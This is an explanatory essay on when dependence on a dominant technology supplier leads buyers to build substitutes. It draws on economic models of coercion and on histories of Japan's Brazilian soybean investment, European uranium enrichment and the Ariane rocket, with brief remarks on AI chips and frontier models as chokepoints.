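# When dependence on a dominant technology supplier leads others to build their own

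## Why dependence is cheap, and when it pays to leave

Technological dependence is when one state or company (the buyer) relies on a technology that another (the supplier) controls. Since the 1970s, many of the leading suppliers have been American. Governments and firms around the world have turned to the United States for enriched uranium, rocket launches, satellite positioning, payment cards, cloud computing and AI chips, mostly because the American product was better or cheaper than anything they could make at home.

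The trouble starts with a cut-off, when the supplier refuses, suspends or restricts a service that the buyer already uses or has been promised. Some buyers then pay for a substitute that lets them do without the supplier, fully or in part. Others protest but keep buying. The reasons for this difference matter now for artificial intelligence, where the US government has experimented with chip quotas for different countries and where two models made by the American company Anthropic were suspended in June 2026.

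An example comes from farming. In June 1973 President Richard Nixon's administration stopped soybean exports to fight inflation. The United States then grew about 70% of the world's soybeans and supplied 90% of Japan's. The embargo had ended by 1 October. *Trade Conflicts and Long-Term Consequences* (Colussi, Coppess and colleagues, 2025) traces what followed. Japan adopted food security as a policy goal and set up an aid agency in 1974. The Japanese and Brazilian governments then spent billions of dollars over roughly 20 years on farming the Cerrado, a Brazilian savannah with poor soil. In 2013 Brazil overtook the United States as a soybean exporter, and by 2024 it was shipping about twice as much.

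Until that summer Japan had little reason to regret the arrangement. American soybeans were plentiful, and buying them cost far less than turning a savannah on the other side of the world into farmland. The embargo was the trigger, the event that moves a buyer from complaining about dependence to funding work on a substitute.

### How a market produces a chokepoint

Dependence on a dominant supplier can grow without anyone planning it. The standard account of how this happens is *Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). It treats the world economy as a set of networks, in which banks, computers or factories are the nodes and the dealings between them are the ties. In most such networks a few nodes end up with far more ties than the rest, because newcomers prefer to connect where many others already have, and because the busiest nodes learn fastest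 from the business that passes through them.

Network effects strengthen the tendency, because a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A rival to Facebook therefore needs both a better product and a way to persuade many people to move at once, since anyone who moves alone finds nobody to talk to. Even the internet, whose designers meant it to have no centre, has become centralised, with about 300 cables carrying 97% of the traffic between continents.

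Businesses built these hubs for efficiency and profit, but a state with legal power over a hub can use it in two other ways, which Farrell and Newman call weaponized interdependence. In the chokepoint effect, the state denies an adversary access to the hub or punishes others for letting the adversary in. In the panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a few guards could watch every inmate, the state leaves the hub open and collects the information that flows through it.

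A chokepoint is a point in a network or supply chain that most users must pass through and that one state can close. Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs suitable laws and agencies, as well as the right location, to close it. For example, the United States, acting with its European allies, could both read bank messaging traffic and shut banks out of the network. It could also read a great deal of internet traffic, work that Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, called "a home game for us". But it had no domestic legal means to make American internet companies cut other states off, and successive administrations thought an open network served American interests better.

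The usual legal instrument for restricting goods and software is the export control, a rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or knowledge go to a foreign person or country. AI has two points of leverage, compute and frontier models. Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time. Customers usually reach them through the maker's servers, so the maker can refuse service and see what customers send. The developer of an open-weight model gives up this control by publishing the trained parameters, which lets anyone run the model without the developer, though they still need enough compute.

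Much trade offers no such leverage. Oil, for example, has so many sellers and is traded so easily that no one can control it from a single point. Chokepoints are not permanent either. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly over the infrastructure of international communication and drew up plans to use it against its enemies, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. Farrell and Newman expect users to stay in a network as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They do not claim to predict which users will reach the point of leaving, or when.

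### The supplier's threat and the buyer's answer

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model the same intuition in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. They use financial services as their worked example but intend the argument to apply to any sector with economies of scale.

In the model, there are many identical countries and one dominant supplier of a global financial service. Each country's banks can combine that service with a home-made one. The global service becomes more productive as banks anywhere use it more, while a home service improves only when the country's own banks use it more. Left to themselves, banks rely heavily on the global service, and the home services stay small and poor. The usual argument for trade and specialisation is sound here as far as it goes, because every country gets a better service than it could have built alone.

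The supplier can then demand a payment or a political concession from each foreign bank and cut off any bank that refuses. Let V be the bank's profit with access, V₀ its profit without access and D the cost of the demand. The bank complies as long as V − D is at least V₀, so the supplier can demand at most V − V₀. This gap measures the supplier's power, and it comes from the same economies of scale that produced the original gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank earns 100 with access and 60 without. The supplier can extract up to 40. It can widen the gap by improving its own service, which raises the 100, and by pressing buyers to use less of their home service, which lowers the 60.

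If the supplier always takes the whole gap, the country keeps 60 whatever the global service is worth. A government that expects this can gain only by raising the 60, which rises as local banks give the home service more business. In the basic model, the best policy is therefore to subsidise the home service and ban the foreign one. If the ban lifts the home service's value from 60 to 75, the country is 15 better off than under coercion, but still 25 worse off than it would be with free access and no coercion.

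Every other government reasons the same way. Each departure makes the global service a little less useful to those who remain, which strengthens their case for leaving, but no government counts this loss to others when it decides. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". In the end, each country relies on its own small system, and all of them, including the supplier, are worse off than if nobody had used coercion or needed protection from it.

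If the supplier can commit in advance to taking only a small fraction of what access is worth, buyers keep using its service and it collects something instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues interpret bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization partly as ways for a dominant power to make its own restraint believable.

The total break-up depends on strong assumptions, namely that a single supplier takes everything it can and that all buyers are alike. The economists treat it as an extreme and claim only that protective policy pushes in that direction. A model of identical countries also cannot explain why one buyer builds its own technology while its neighbour does not. Frieden (2026), in *Comment*, a response to a related survey by the same three economists, points to domestic politics, which the model leaves out. Governments answer to domestic groups,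 and the groups that profit from a network gain influence as it grows, so they keep their government in it. The process can also reverse, and speed up as the network breaks up.

The order of events in the model does carry over to real cases. Governments choose their protective policies before the supplier makes its threat, because a country that has just lost its financial system cannot build another in time. A substitute started after a cut-off can help only with the next one.

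### The last few per cent

A buyer need not replace the supplier to escape most of its power. Clayton and colleagues show this with a formula for what happens when the supplier withdraws from a basket of imported inputs. The cost of the basket to the buyer rises by the factor

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

where ω is the share of the basket that the supplier controls and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily users can swap one country's version for another's. "Cost" here includes the damage from making do with a worse mix, as well as the bill. The economists set σ at 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace, and at 6 for other goods and services. Those values give the following increases.

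| Share the supplier controls | Financial services | Other goods and services |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 80% | 7.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 85% | 11 times | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 19 times | 1.6 times |
| 95% | 47 times | 1.8 times |
| 99% | 367 times | 2.5 times |

In finance, a fall in the supplier's share from 95% to 85% cuts the factor by three quarters. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) write in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, a version of the argument for general readers, that an alternative provider with even 10% of the market is enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure. The United States would lose more power as that provider grew from 1% to 10% than from any later gain of the same size, so the tiny market share of Chinese financial services is less reassuring than American officials take it to be.

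The table overstates the effect on a whole economy because buyers can also fall back on suppliers at home, which the economists' full measure takes into account. In a hypothetical country that buys a fifth of its financial services abroad, a fall in the supplier's share from 90% to 80% lowers the supplier's power by about a third on the full measure, compared with well over half on the simple formula. On the full measure, that fall still removes more than four times as much power as a fall from 50% to 40%. A bigger worry is that the calculation holds prices constant, so it assumes the small alternative provider can serve every new customer, which a maker of scarce equipment with a full order book could not do.

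Using data for 2019, the same economists estimate that the United States and its allies often control more than 80% or 90% of the financial services that other countries import, while nearly all of China's leverage comes from manufactured goods. In most industries, no supplier has enough control to make buyers give in to a threat. A buyer that wants to protect itself can therefore focus on a few inputs and leave the rest of its trade unchanged.

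### A break-even rule

Simple arithmetic helps with the separate question of whether a particular substitute is worth its price. The rule below is an illustration, and all its figures are invented.

Let p be the chance of a cut-off in any year, L the loss a cut-off causes, and q the share of that loss the substitute avoids. Let c be the extra yearly cost of running the substitute, including whatever users lose in ordinary years by working with a poorer product. Let K be the cost of construction, spread evenly over T years; N the number of years the substitute then lasts; and r the discount rate, the yearly rate at which money now is worth more than money later. Each year of service brings an expected benefit of p × q × L. Building pays when that benefit exceeds c plus a yearly charge A that recovers the construction cost with interest:

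p > (c + A) / (q × L), where A = (K / T) × ((1 + r)^T − 1) / (1 − (1 + r)^−N)

Suppose a substitute costs 10 billion to build, spread evenly over ten years, and an extra 0.5 billion a year to run. It lasts 30 years and would prevent the entire 40 billion loss from a cut-off. At a 3% discount rate, construction costs with interest reach 11.5 billion by opening day, or about 0.58 billion a year over the substitute's life. Adding the extra running costs brings the total to 1.08 billion a year. Building therefore pays if the chance of a cut-off is above about 2.7% a year, which is 1.08 billion divided by 40 billion.

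| Change to the base case | Yearly chance of a cut-off above which building pays |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| Discount rate of 7% | 4.0% |
| Substitute avoids half the loss | 5.4% |
| Substitute lasts 5 years | 7.5% |
| Avoids half the loss and lasts 5 years | 15.0% |

At a yearly risk of 2.7%, the chance of at least one cut-off over 30 years is better than even. There is also about a one in four chance that a cut-off comes during the ten years of construction, before the money spent provides any protection.

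Whether it pays to leave depends heavily on how long the technology stays useful, which varies widely. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) contrasts optical fibre from the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, which went on to serve the later internet, with AI chips, which lose value quickly as more efficient generations replace them. A data centre's building and power supply may last, but its processors are closer to the five-year row of the table, so a buyer of compute who wants to stay independent has to keep paying to replace them.

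No government knows p. Frieden argues that states' goals may be unknowable in practice, because their statements and conduct are both partly strategic. This helps explain why a trigger can matter far more than the damage it does would suggest. The soybean embargo lasted under four months, but Japan learned from it that the United States would break contracts with a close ally, without consulting it, to hold down prices at home. A buyer who raises its estimate of p from 1% to 4% after such an event crosses the threshold in the base case, even though L, K and every other figure stay the same.

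The loss L also depends on who counts it. A single company bears only its own share of the damage from a cut-off, and its use alone does little to improve a domestic service that needs many users. It will therefore usually stay with the supplier even when its government would prefer it to leave. This is the economic argument for spending public money on a substitute, and for captive demand, in which a government requires customers, usually public bodies, to use the substitute whatever its price or quality.

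So far the rule counts a substitute as useful only when a cut-off happens. A working substitute can also make the supplier less willing to threaten one, because the supplier would gain less from the threat. Suppose a substitute that avoids half the loss also halves the chance of a cut-off. The threshold then drops from 5.4% to 3.6%, and a mediocre system that stands idle in most years may still repay its cost. The supplier may also lower its price or relax its terms until the substitute looks like a waste of money. That may be the best outcome for the buyer, though the spending on the substitute will be hard to defend in a budget debate.

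### Which efforts people remember

Nixon's soybean embargo probably brought Japanese money to Brazil sooner than it would otherwise have come, but it did not start Brazil's soybean industry. The chronology does not support the claim, carried by CNN (2019), that the embargo "created the Brazilian soybean industry". *Background of the Cerrados Agricultural Development*, a report by JICA, the Japanese aid agency that took part, dates a Brazilian settlement scheme in the Cerrado to 1973 and a larger federal programme to 1975–1982. The joint programme with Japan began only in 1979. JICA names the embargo as a stimulus to production that was already growing, alongside migration by farmers from the south, the arrival of multinational grain companies, a domestic machinery industry and a pricing rule that gave remote farms cheap fuel. *Japan's 21-year aid program helped put Brazil on the soybean map*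 lists the embargo fifth among its factors, after the breeding of soybean varieties for low latitudes. Colussi and colleagues also caution that correlation may not be causation.

People retell the soybean story because it ended in a dramatic success, and remembering such cases also distorts their view of how often cut-offs lead to substitutes. Imagine that twenty buyers suffer the same cut-off, five of them start work on a substitute and two finish it. Someone who studies only those two will conclude that cut-offs produce substitutes, although the rate is one in ten. Evidence of failure is scarce because cancelled projects leave little behind and decisions to do nothing often leave no record.

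Clayton and colleagues observe in their article for general readers that the most powerful threats are never carried out, because the target complies. The cut-offs that do happen therefore come disproportionately from disputes in which the buyer refused to give way, perhaps because it already had an alternative. To partly correct for this, the economists use large language models to search companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports for pressure that governments applied without carrying out a threat. They find that Western firms largely reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China.

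A fair comparison of substitutes has to include buyers who relied on the same supplier and built nothing. Six facts make it possible to compare the projects of those who did build: the trigger, the date of the funding decision, the date of first service, the public cost, the quality relative to the supplier's product, and the share of use taken from the supplier. The two dates show whether work began before the supposed trigger, as it did in the Cerrado. The share of use is easy to leave out, but a government can open a substitute on time, at a quality close to the original, while almost everyone keeps using the supplier.

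## Uranium enrichment: how the United States lost its monopoly among allies

Most nuclear power stations run on enriched uranium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the usual kind of reactor, which is cooled by ordinary water, needs about 3%. Enrichment plants raise the proportion and charge by the separative work unit, a measure of the effort needed to separate the isotopes. A 1,000-megawatt reactor uses 80,000 to 120,000 units a year, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, a study for the US Congress (Mahrenholz and Quasebarth, 1983). Enrichment made up less than 5% of what American households paid for electricity, so its price matters little to a utility, but a very expensive reactor cannot run without it.

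*Nuclear Fuel Assurance*, an MIT study by Neff and Jacoby (1979), estimated that an interruption of enrichment could take several years to have much effect on power output, because fuel takes so long to make and utilities hold large stocks. Buyers worried more about getting their next contract, since a utility has to secure fuel years before a new reactor opens.

### Cheap fuel with conditions attached

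The US government built three enrichment plants for its weapons programme in the 1940s and early 1950s. They used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps push uranium, as a gas, through porous walls. The lighter molecules get through slightly faster, and after as many as 1,500 passes the gas is rich enough for a reactor. Once the weapons programme no longer needed all this capacity, Washington offered the surplus to friendly countries. It signed 22 cooperation agreements in 1955 alone.

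The agreements generally gave the United States the right to inspect, and to approve or refuse any transfer of American fuel to a third country and any reprocessing. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel, and plutonium can be used in reactors or bombs. Neff and Jacoby call such terms a "sovereign" cost, which buyers bear in addition to the price.

The United States charged little for enrichment. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the plants, charged $26 per unit of enrichment and promised a ceiling of $30, adjustable only for the cost of power and labour (Montange, 1986, *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program*). When the commission tried to set prices as a profit-making company would, Congress changed the law in 1970 to base prices on recovering costs. Most customers chose a contract that let them order whatever their reactors turned out to need, with no minimum.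 Between 1969 and 1979 the American plants met between 70% and 100% of the non-communist world's demand.

The arrangement suited countries that only wanted electricity. But by 1969, West Germany's Kraftwerk Union was exporting reactors of its own design, and its foreign customers still had to get their fuel from the US government, the home government of its main American rivals. Neff and Jacoby think Europe's new reactor makers very likely saw the American monopoly as a commercial handicap.

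### The supplier changes its terms

In January 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission announced a much stricter enrichment contract. Customers now had to commit eight years before the first delivery, order about ten years of fuel and pay heavy penalties if they cancelled. The new contract also had no price ceiling. The commission expected nuclear power to grow so fast that the world would need as many as 11 more enrichment plants of the existing size, and it wanted private American companies to build them. Firm orders far in advance would give those companies a market.

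The new rules set off a rush of orders. Utilities whose reactors would need their first fuel before mid-1982 had until 30 June 1974 to sign, so they ordered enrichment for every reactor they might build. In 1975 GAO, the auditing office of Congress, reported that existing contracts and pending requests covered reactors with a total capacity of 364,000 megawatts. The three plants could supply reactors totaling 290,000 megawatts, or 320,000 if the commission ran them differently and used more natural uranium.

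On 9 June 1974 the commission stopped signing contracts. In August it gave firm contracts to all 15 American requests in the queue and to 33 of the 78 foreign ones. The other 45 foreign customers received only conditional offers, which depended on whether regulators would allow reactors to run on recycled plutonium. President Nixon promised that the United States would supply these customers whatever the regulators decided. The commission then closed its order book, which stayed closed until 1978.

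Although the halt left no working reactor short of fuel, it was still a cut-off, because the cooperation agreements had promised foreign buyers "equitable access", which American officials had always taken to mean first come, first served. During the suspension the commission signed provisional contracts with Egypt, Israel and Iran to honour commitments Nixon had made to them, and other buyers could see that a place in the queue now depended partly on the president.

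The shortage never came. Demand for electricity slowed after the oil price rises, and utilities cancelled many reactors. Montange estimates that the official demand forecasts were about ten times too high. GAO found that the American plants were running at about 40% of capacity around 1980.

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful uses. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Under the Act, foreign buyers had to accept international inspection of all their peaceful nuclear facilities, not only those that used American material. The Act also extended the American right to approve reprocessing and required the government to renegotiate existing agreements. France, West Germany, Britain and Japan were all operating reprocessing plants, and many other governments planned to use plutonium as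 fuel. In 1979 staff of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reported that Europeans found American policy "erratic, disruptive and restrictive", and warned that Europe might seek greater independence.

### Two European substitutes

By then Europe had two enrichment companies of its own.

| | Urenco | Eurodif |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | Britain, the Netherlands, West Germany | France, Belgium, Italy, Spain, later Iran |
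| Technology | Centrifuge | Gaseous diffusion |
| Founding agreement | Treaty of Almelo, 1970 | Agreement in 1972, company in 1973 |
| First commercial deliveries | 1976 | 1979 |
| Capacity in 1983, units a year | 1 million | 10.8 million |

Urenco's centrifuges spin uranium gas in a fast rotor, which throws the heavier molecules outwards. They need about 5% of the electricity that diffusion uses. France chose diffusion, the older method, which it had already mastered for its weapons, and built its plant at Tricastin in the Rhône valley. The plant was soon the largest outside the United States and the Soviet Union. If it had used as much electricity per unit of enrichment as the American plants, it would have drawn about 2,400 megawatts at full output, as much as two or three large reactors produce.

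In the same years, an American group led by the engineering company Bechtel proposed a diffusion plant with a capacity of 9 million units a year at nearly $3 billion in 1974 dollars, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*. At the same cost per unit of capacity, Eurodif's French plant would have cost roughly $3.5 billion, though French costs may have differed a good deal. Urenco spent its money in smaller steps because a centrifuge plant can be expanded a few machines at a time.

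Enriched uranium is a standard product, so the quality of these substitutes depended on price and reliability. They cost more at first. In March 1981, Eurodif charged about $180 a unit and the United States charged $110. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor that used 100,000 units a year, the difference was $7 million. Spread over a typical year's output, this protection against an idle reactor added about a tenth of a cent to a kilowatt-hour of electricity, for which American households then paid about 7 cents.

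Many of the two companies' future customers also made firm commitments while the plants were being built, often agreeing to pay for a fixed quantity each year whether or not they took it. This gave the companies something close to captive demand, but some partners bought far more than they needed. Italy was entitled to a quarter of Eurodif's output, enough for 23,000 megawatts of reactors, when it expected to have at most 4,000 megawatts in the early to mid-1980s.

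### The American share falls

The American share of the enrichment market fell between 1979 and 1999, although the figures for different years measure slightly different things. In early 1979 American contracts still covered roughly 90% of demand outside the centrally planned economies. By the end of 1982 the United States supplied less than 60% of the foreign market, and by the mid-1980s its share of the world market was 47%. In 1998 and early 1999 the American producer won 41% of new long-term sales, against 31% for Urenco and 19% for Eurodif, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

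Price explains much of the decline after 1980. The American charge rose from $26 a unit in 1967 to $42 in 1974 and $139 in 1982, a fivefold increase while consumer prices roughly tripled. Electricity made up about 85% of the cost of diffusion, and the law required the government to recover its full costs even when its plants were half idle. Eurodif had more freedom to set prices, and its price fell to about $100 by August 1982, helped by French state support and a 30% drop in the franc against the dollar. Even American utilities, which had strong political reasons to buy at home, began buying surplus European units on the second-hand market.

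### How much the American decisions explain

Europe's nuclear industry association began planning its own enrichment ventures in 1968, and President Georges Pompidou launched the French project in late 1969. The Treaty of Almelo followed in 1970 and the Eurodif agreement in 1972, all before the first of the American changes. These dates contradict Montange's claim that the closing of the order book forced foreign governments to develop competing plants. They also weaken the explanation given by Mahrenholz and Quasebarth, who list the 1973 oil embargo, the 1974 halt and the approach of the 1978 Act as reasons why foreign capacity grew. Those events may have kept governments paying, but they cannot have persuaded them to start.

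Commercial ambition and existing nuclear programmes explain the start better. Britain and France already had enrichment plants large enough for their own needs at the time, and both had reactor industries to protect. American conduct played some part even then. In 1971 Washington offered to cooperate with its allies on new enrichment plants, partly to limit the spread of centrifuges, but it insisted on protecting American component sales and keeping its access to every enrichment market. Neff and Jacoby judge that the offer only strengthened the suspicion that the United States was using security arguments to cover its commercial interests.

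The halt did have effects of its own. In July 1974 a British minister told Parliament that the European Community's governments had passed a resolution on building enrichment capacity in the Community (Hansard, 1974). When the NRC began to examine sensitive exports more closely in 1975, West Germany's research minister said this showed "the need to become as independent as possible from foreign energy sources". Fear of a shortage also led Eurodif's partners to announce a second plant of the same size, Coredif, and South Africa, Brazil and Japan to announce plants too.

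These later projects produced little. Nobody built Coredif, and in 1983 Japan and South Africa could each produce less than a million units a year. The projects that took customers from the United States were already under way when it stopped taking orders. When a supplier cuts off buyers, rivals with a half-built alternative gain customers, but if no alternative is that far along, the cut-off may lead only to announcements of new projects.

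GAO's evidence suggests that the halt lost the United States customers, though fewer than critics claimed. In March 1974, three months before the halt, the commission's Brussels office reported that European utilities had little interest in American contracts, partly because they expected to buy from Urenco and Eurodif. They changed their minds in June, when the deadline neared and doubts had arisen about both projects' schedules. The halt then left most of them with conditional offers. In the five years after the order book reopened in 1978, the United States won only three new contracts, all for reactors that Egypt planned, but few utilities anywhere were ordering reactors by then. Similarly, a 1979 NRC memo recorded with regret the loss of four German and Spanish contracts, but noted that the reactors' owners had cancelled or delayed them.

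The 1978 Act is even harder to blame, because Urenco was already delivering when it passed and Eurodif's plant was nearly ready. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) tried to measure the policy's effect on American exports but could not determine it. The American share of reactor exports fell from 86% in 1970–1973 to under 50% in 1974–1979, mostly before the Act passed.

### Those who stayed with the American supplier

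Japan depended on American enrichment as heavily as any ally and accepted the strict new contracts most readily. It had submitted 24 requests by the end of April 1974, when Europeans were still hesitating, and had paid $321 million for advance purchases over the previous two years. On a first-come, first-served basis, Japan would have received firm contracts for 25 of its 27 requests, and Western Europe for one of its 33. The commission thought this unfair and moved five of Japan's firm contracts to France, West Germany and Spain.

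The countries that gained were all partners in Urenco or Eurodif, while Japan, the most loyal customer, lost out. GAO records no sign that American officials meant to reward buyers who had alternatives, and the commission's chairman presented the change as a matter of balance. Japanese utilities kept buying even so, and in the late 1990s they were still customers of the American and European enrichers. Japan worked on centrifuges, but its output in 1983 was tiny compared with its needs.

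South Korea, Mexico and Yugoslavia did not build enrichment plants. Foreign customers signed 27 of the conditional contracts offered in 1974, and by 1977 they had given up 25. Some had obtained firm contracts that other utilities no longer wanted. South Korea held the last two and converted them into firm American contracts. Mexico and Yugoslavia were buying American reactors, and the commission gave their fuel requests priority because of promises it had made through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

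Other buyers reduced their dependence by adding a second supplier, which was quicker and cheaper than building a plant. The Soviet Union, though a Cold War adversary, sold enrichment at slightly below American prices, and utilities in Sweden, Finland and Austria signed contracts with it from 1970. Sweden, a founding member of Eurodif, left the consortium. Countries that built their own plants also bought Soviet enrichment, and West Germany became the Soviet Union's largest customer.

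### The United States rebuilds

In the late 1970s the United States tried to modernise by starting a centrifuge plant near Portsmouth, Ohio. It spent about $2.8 billion on the plant before the Department of Energy abandoned it in 1985. Congress later turned the government's enrichment business into a private company, USEC, which kept running the old diffusion plants. Breakthrough Journal's *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)*, an opinion article, points out that only the United States privatised enrichment in this way, while the French government kept its enrichment company and Urenco remained largely in state hands. France closed the Tricastin diffusion plant in 2012 and replaced it with centrifuges. The last American diffusion plant, at Paducah in Kentucky, closed in 2013 with no successor.

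Urenco now owns the only commercial enrichment plant in the United States, in New Mexico. In August 2026 the US energy secretary attended the groundbreaking for its expansion, as World Nuclear News' *Urenco breaks ground for new enrichment capacity* (2026) reports. The United States imports 20% to 25% of its enriched uranium from Russia, according to Energy Department figures in EconoTimes' *Centrus Begins Shipping Equipment for Ohio Uranium Expansion* (2026). Congress banned these imports in 2024 but allowed waivers until the end of 2027, because American utilities still needed the Russian uranium.

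The US government is now paying to rebuild domestic enrichment. On 1 July 2026 Centrus Energy, the successor to USEC, announced a $900 million contract with the Department of Energy (*Centrus Signs Contract with Department of Energy for $900 Million Award*, 2026). Options for further purchases could raise the total to $1.07 billion. The contract is for fuel with a higher share of uranium-235 than ordinary reactors use, which several new reactor designs need. It funds part of a larger expansion at Piketon, Ohio, on the site of the centrifuge plant that the government gave up in 1985. World Nuclear News puts the cost of the expansion in the billions of dollars (*Centrus ships first centrifuge for Piketon plant expansion*, 2026). The first new centrifuge left the factory in Tennessee at the end of October 2026, and Centrus expects the added capacity to start operating in 2029, sixteen years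 after Paducah closed.

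## Rockets, satellites and satellite internet: three European responses

While France was planning its enrichment plant at Tricastin, it was also trying to end its dependence on American rockets. Most communications satellites of the time went into geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite matches the Earth's rotation and stays over one spot. In the early 1970s, European governments had to ask the American space agency NASA or the Soviet Union to launch satellites into this orbit.

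Western European governments set up an organisation, ELDO, in 1964 to build their own launcher. Different countries built the stages of its Europa rocket, and the launches kept failing. Britain, which supplied the first stage, argued from 1966 that Europe should rely on American rockets, and estimates at the time put the cost of ELDO's launchers at about twice that of American ones. West Germany lost faith after another failure in November 1971, and the governments cancelled the rocket in April 1973.

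### What the United States offered for Symphonie

Symphonie was a pair of communications satellites that France and West Germany designed together in the late 1960s. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* describes it as a planned competitor to Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first global satellite network. The American company Comsat managed Intelsat and at first held 61% of the votes, and in the early 1970s Intelsat still spent 92% of its money in the United States. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered government agencies not to give other countries help that would significantly encourage their own communications satellite systems.

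American officials relaxed this order in the following years, but they attached conditions to every launch they offered.

| Date | Offer |
|---|---|
| October 1968 | NASA would launch Symphonie for a fee if both sides agreed that it was experimental |
| October 1970 | Launches for any peaceful purpose if Europe joined NASA's next big programme; Intelsat's members could object to a communications satellite |
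| February 1971 | A European communications satellite would need two-thirds of Intelsat's members to vote in favour |
| September 1971 | Europe no longer had to join the NASA programme, but the two-thirds vote stayed |
| October 1972 | President Nixon offered launches to any country for peaceful satellites that met its international obligations |
| June 1974 | NASA would launch both Symphonie satellites as experiments, with any later operational use subject to Intelsat |

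The 1970 offer was expensive. A senior U.S. State Department official wrote that the promise of launches was "entirely subject to a substantial European participation" in the programme that would follow the Moon landings. NASA wanted Europe to pay at least 10% of the cost of the space shuttle, or about $1 billion over ten years. Europe expected to spend about that much on its own rocket and could not afford both.

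French officials suspected that this was the purpose. According to Sebesta's (1995) history for the European Space Agency, *United States–European space cooperation in the post-Apollo programme*, NASA's head, Thomas Paine, told Nixon in 1969 that he wanted to help Europeans avoid "wasting of resources on obsolescent developments". But in March 1970 Paine told a Senate committee that arbitrary limits on American launches could push Europe to act alone for political reasons.

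### How firm was the refusal?

ArianeGroup, which builds the Ariane rockets today, says in *The genesis of Ariane 1* that the impetus for them was the American refusal to launch Symphonie without "a draconian non-compete clause". The documents support a milder account. NASA offered to launch the satellites as early as 1968, and launched them in December 1974 and August 1975. The final terms cannot have caused the decision to build Ariane, because European ministers approved the rocket eleven months before the three governments fixed those terms. The treaty record, *Launching of French-German Symphonie communications satellites*, shows that the governments exchanged the notes fixing them on 21 and 24 June 1974.

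For anyone who wanted to sell telephone calls, though, the offers came close to a refusal. An operator would have had to design a satellite, then ask an organisation it meant to compete with for a two-thirds vote, and only then learn whether it could have a rocket. Nixon's 1972 statement did not settle the matter, because Europeans thought it made Intelsat's vote binding, while American officials insisted that it left them free to decide otherwise.

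André Lebeau, a French space official who helped to conceive Ariane, later judged that its supporters could never have won the decision if the United States had sold the two launches without special conditions. He was not a neutral observer, since he took part in the argument, but he claims less than ArianeGroup does. He credits the conditions with winning over doubtful governments, not with giving France the idea. France and Belgium had supported a European launcher throughout, and the French government had said it would build ELDO's next model alone if it had to. As with uranium enrichment, the substitute was already planned when the supplier's conduct made it easier to fund.

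### Ariane's cost and its customers

Ministers meeting in Brussels on 31 July 1973 approved three projects in one bargain. West Germany got Spacelab, a laboratory to fly inside the American shuttle, Britain got a maritime communications satellite, and France got the Ariane rocket. Britain's contribution to Ariane was only 2.47%. Yver (1973) warned in a report to the French Senate, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, that if one project failed, the other two would too.

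The ministers budgeted 2,470 million francs for Ariane, roughly $550 million at the time, and France agreed to pay about 1,605 million. The budget excluded inflation, the running costs of the launch site in French Guiana and the pay of the French space agency's project team. To avoid repeating the Europa failures, the governments put France in charge of the whole rocket, and the engineers chose a simple design. *Le Monde* calculated that Ariane would be 15 years behind American rockets when it flew. Yver did not see this as a reason to reject Ariane, since the aim was independence, and he expected the older technology to reduce the risk.

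Ariane took six years and five months to reach the launch pad. ESA's *A race against time* describes the last-minute faults that stopped its first two launch attempts. The rocket flew on the third attempt, on 24 December 1979.

European governments launched too few satellites to keep a rocket factory busy, so Ariane had to find customers abroad. The first was Intelsat, which placed an order in 1977, as one of the founders of Arianespace, the company that sold the launches, recalls in Via Satellite (2026). The American conditions that protected Intelsat had also helped to justify building Ariane. By 1996 Arianespace had about 60% of the world's commercial satellite launches, according to *Don't worry about one flop on the launch pad* (Wilkie, 1996). It owed part of this success to the US government's mistake of staking its launch business on the shuttle. After the shuttle *Challenger* broke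 apart in January 1986, the government stopped selling shuttle flights to commercial satellite operators.

Other American allies accepted the terms. Britain cancelled its own small launcher, Black Arrow, in 1971 and bought American launches for its military satellites. NASA launched Canada's first domestic communications satellite in 1972. Japan built rockets under American licence, but had to agree not to launch other countries' satellites without permission. It did not fly a large rocket wholly of its own design until 1994.

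### Europe buys American launches again

Four decades after Ariane's first flight, Europe was again paying an American supplier to launch its satellites. SpaceX had cut its costs by learning to land and reuse the first stage of its Falcon 9 rocket. In 2014 even Airbus, one of Ariane's makers and a part-owner of Arianespace, tried to book a SpaceX launch for a telecoms satellite. Forrester (2014), in *Airbus "scandalous" say French*, reports that a French senator called this playing against your own team. He pointed out that Europe had adopted a policy of "European preference" for government launches, a form of captive demand.

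In December 2014 ESA's member governments approved Ariane 6, a cheaper successor to Ariane 5 with a first stage that is not reused. They planned a first launch in 2020, but it took place on 9 July 2024. In the meantime Europe lost its other rockets. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia withdrew its staff from French Guiana and ended launches there of the Soyuz rocket, which Europe used for medium-sized satellites. Europe's smaller Vega C failed on its first commercial flight that December, and Ariane 5 flew for the last time in July 2023.

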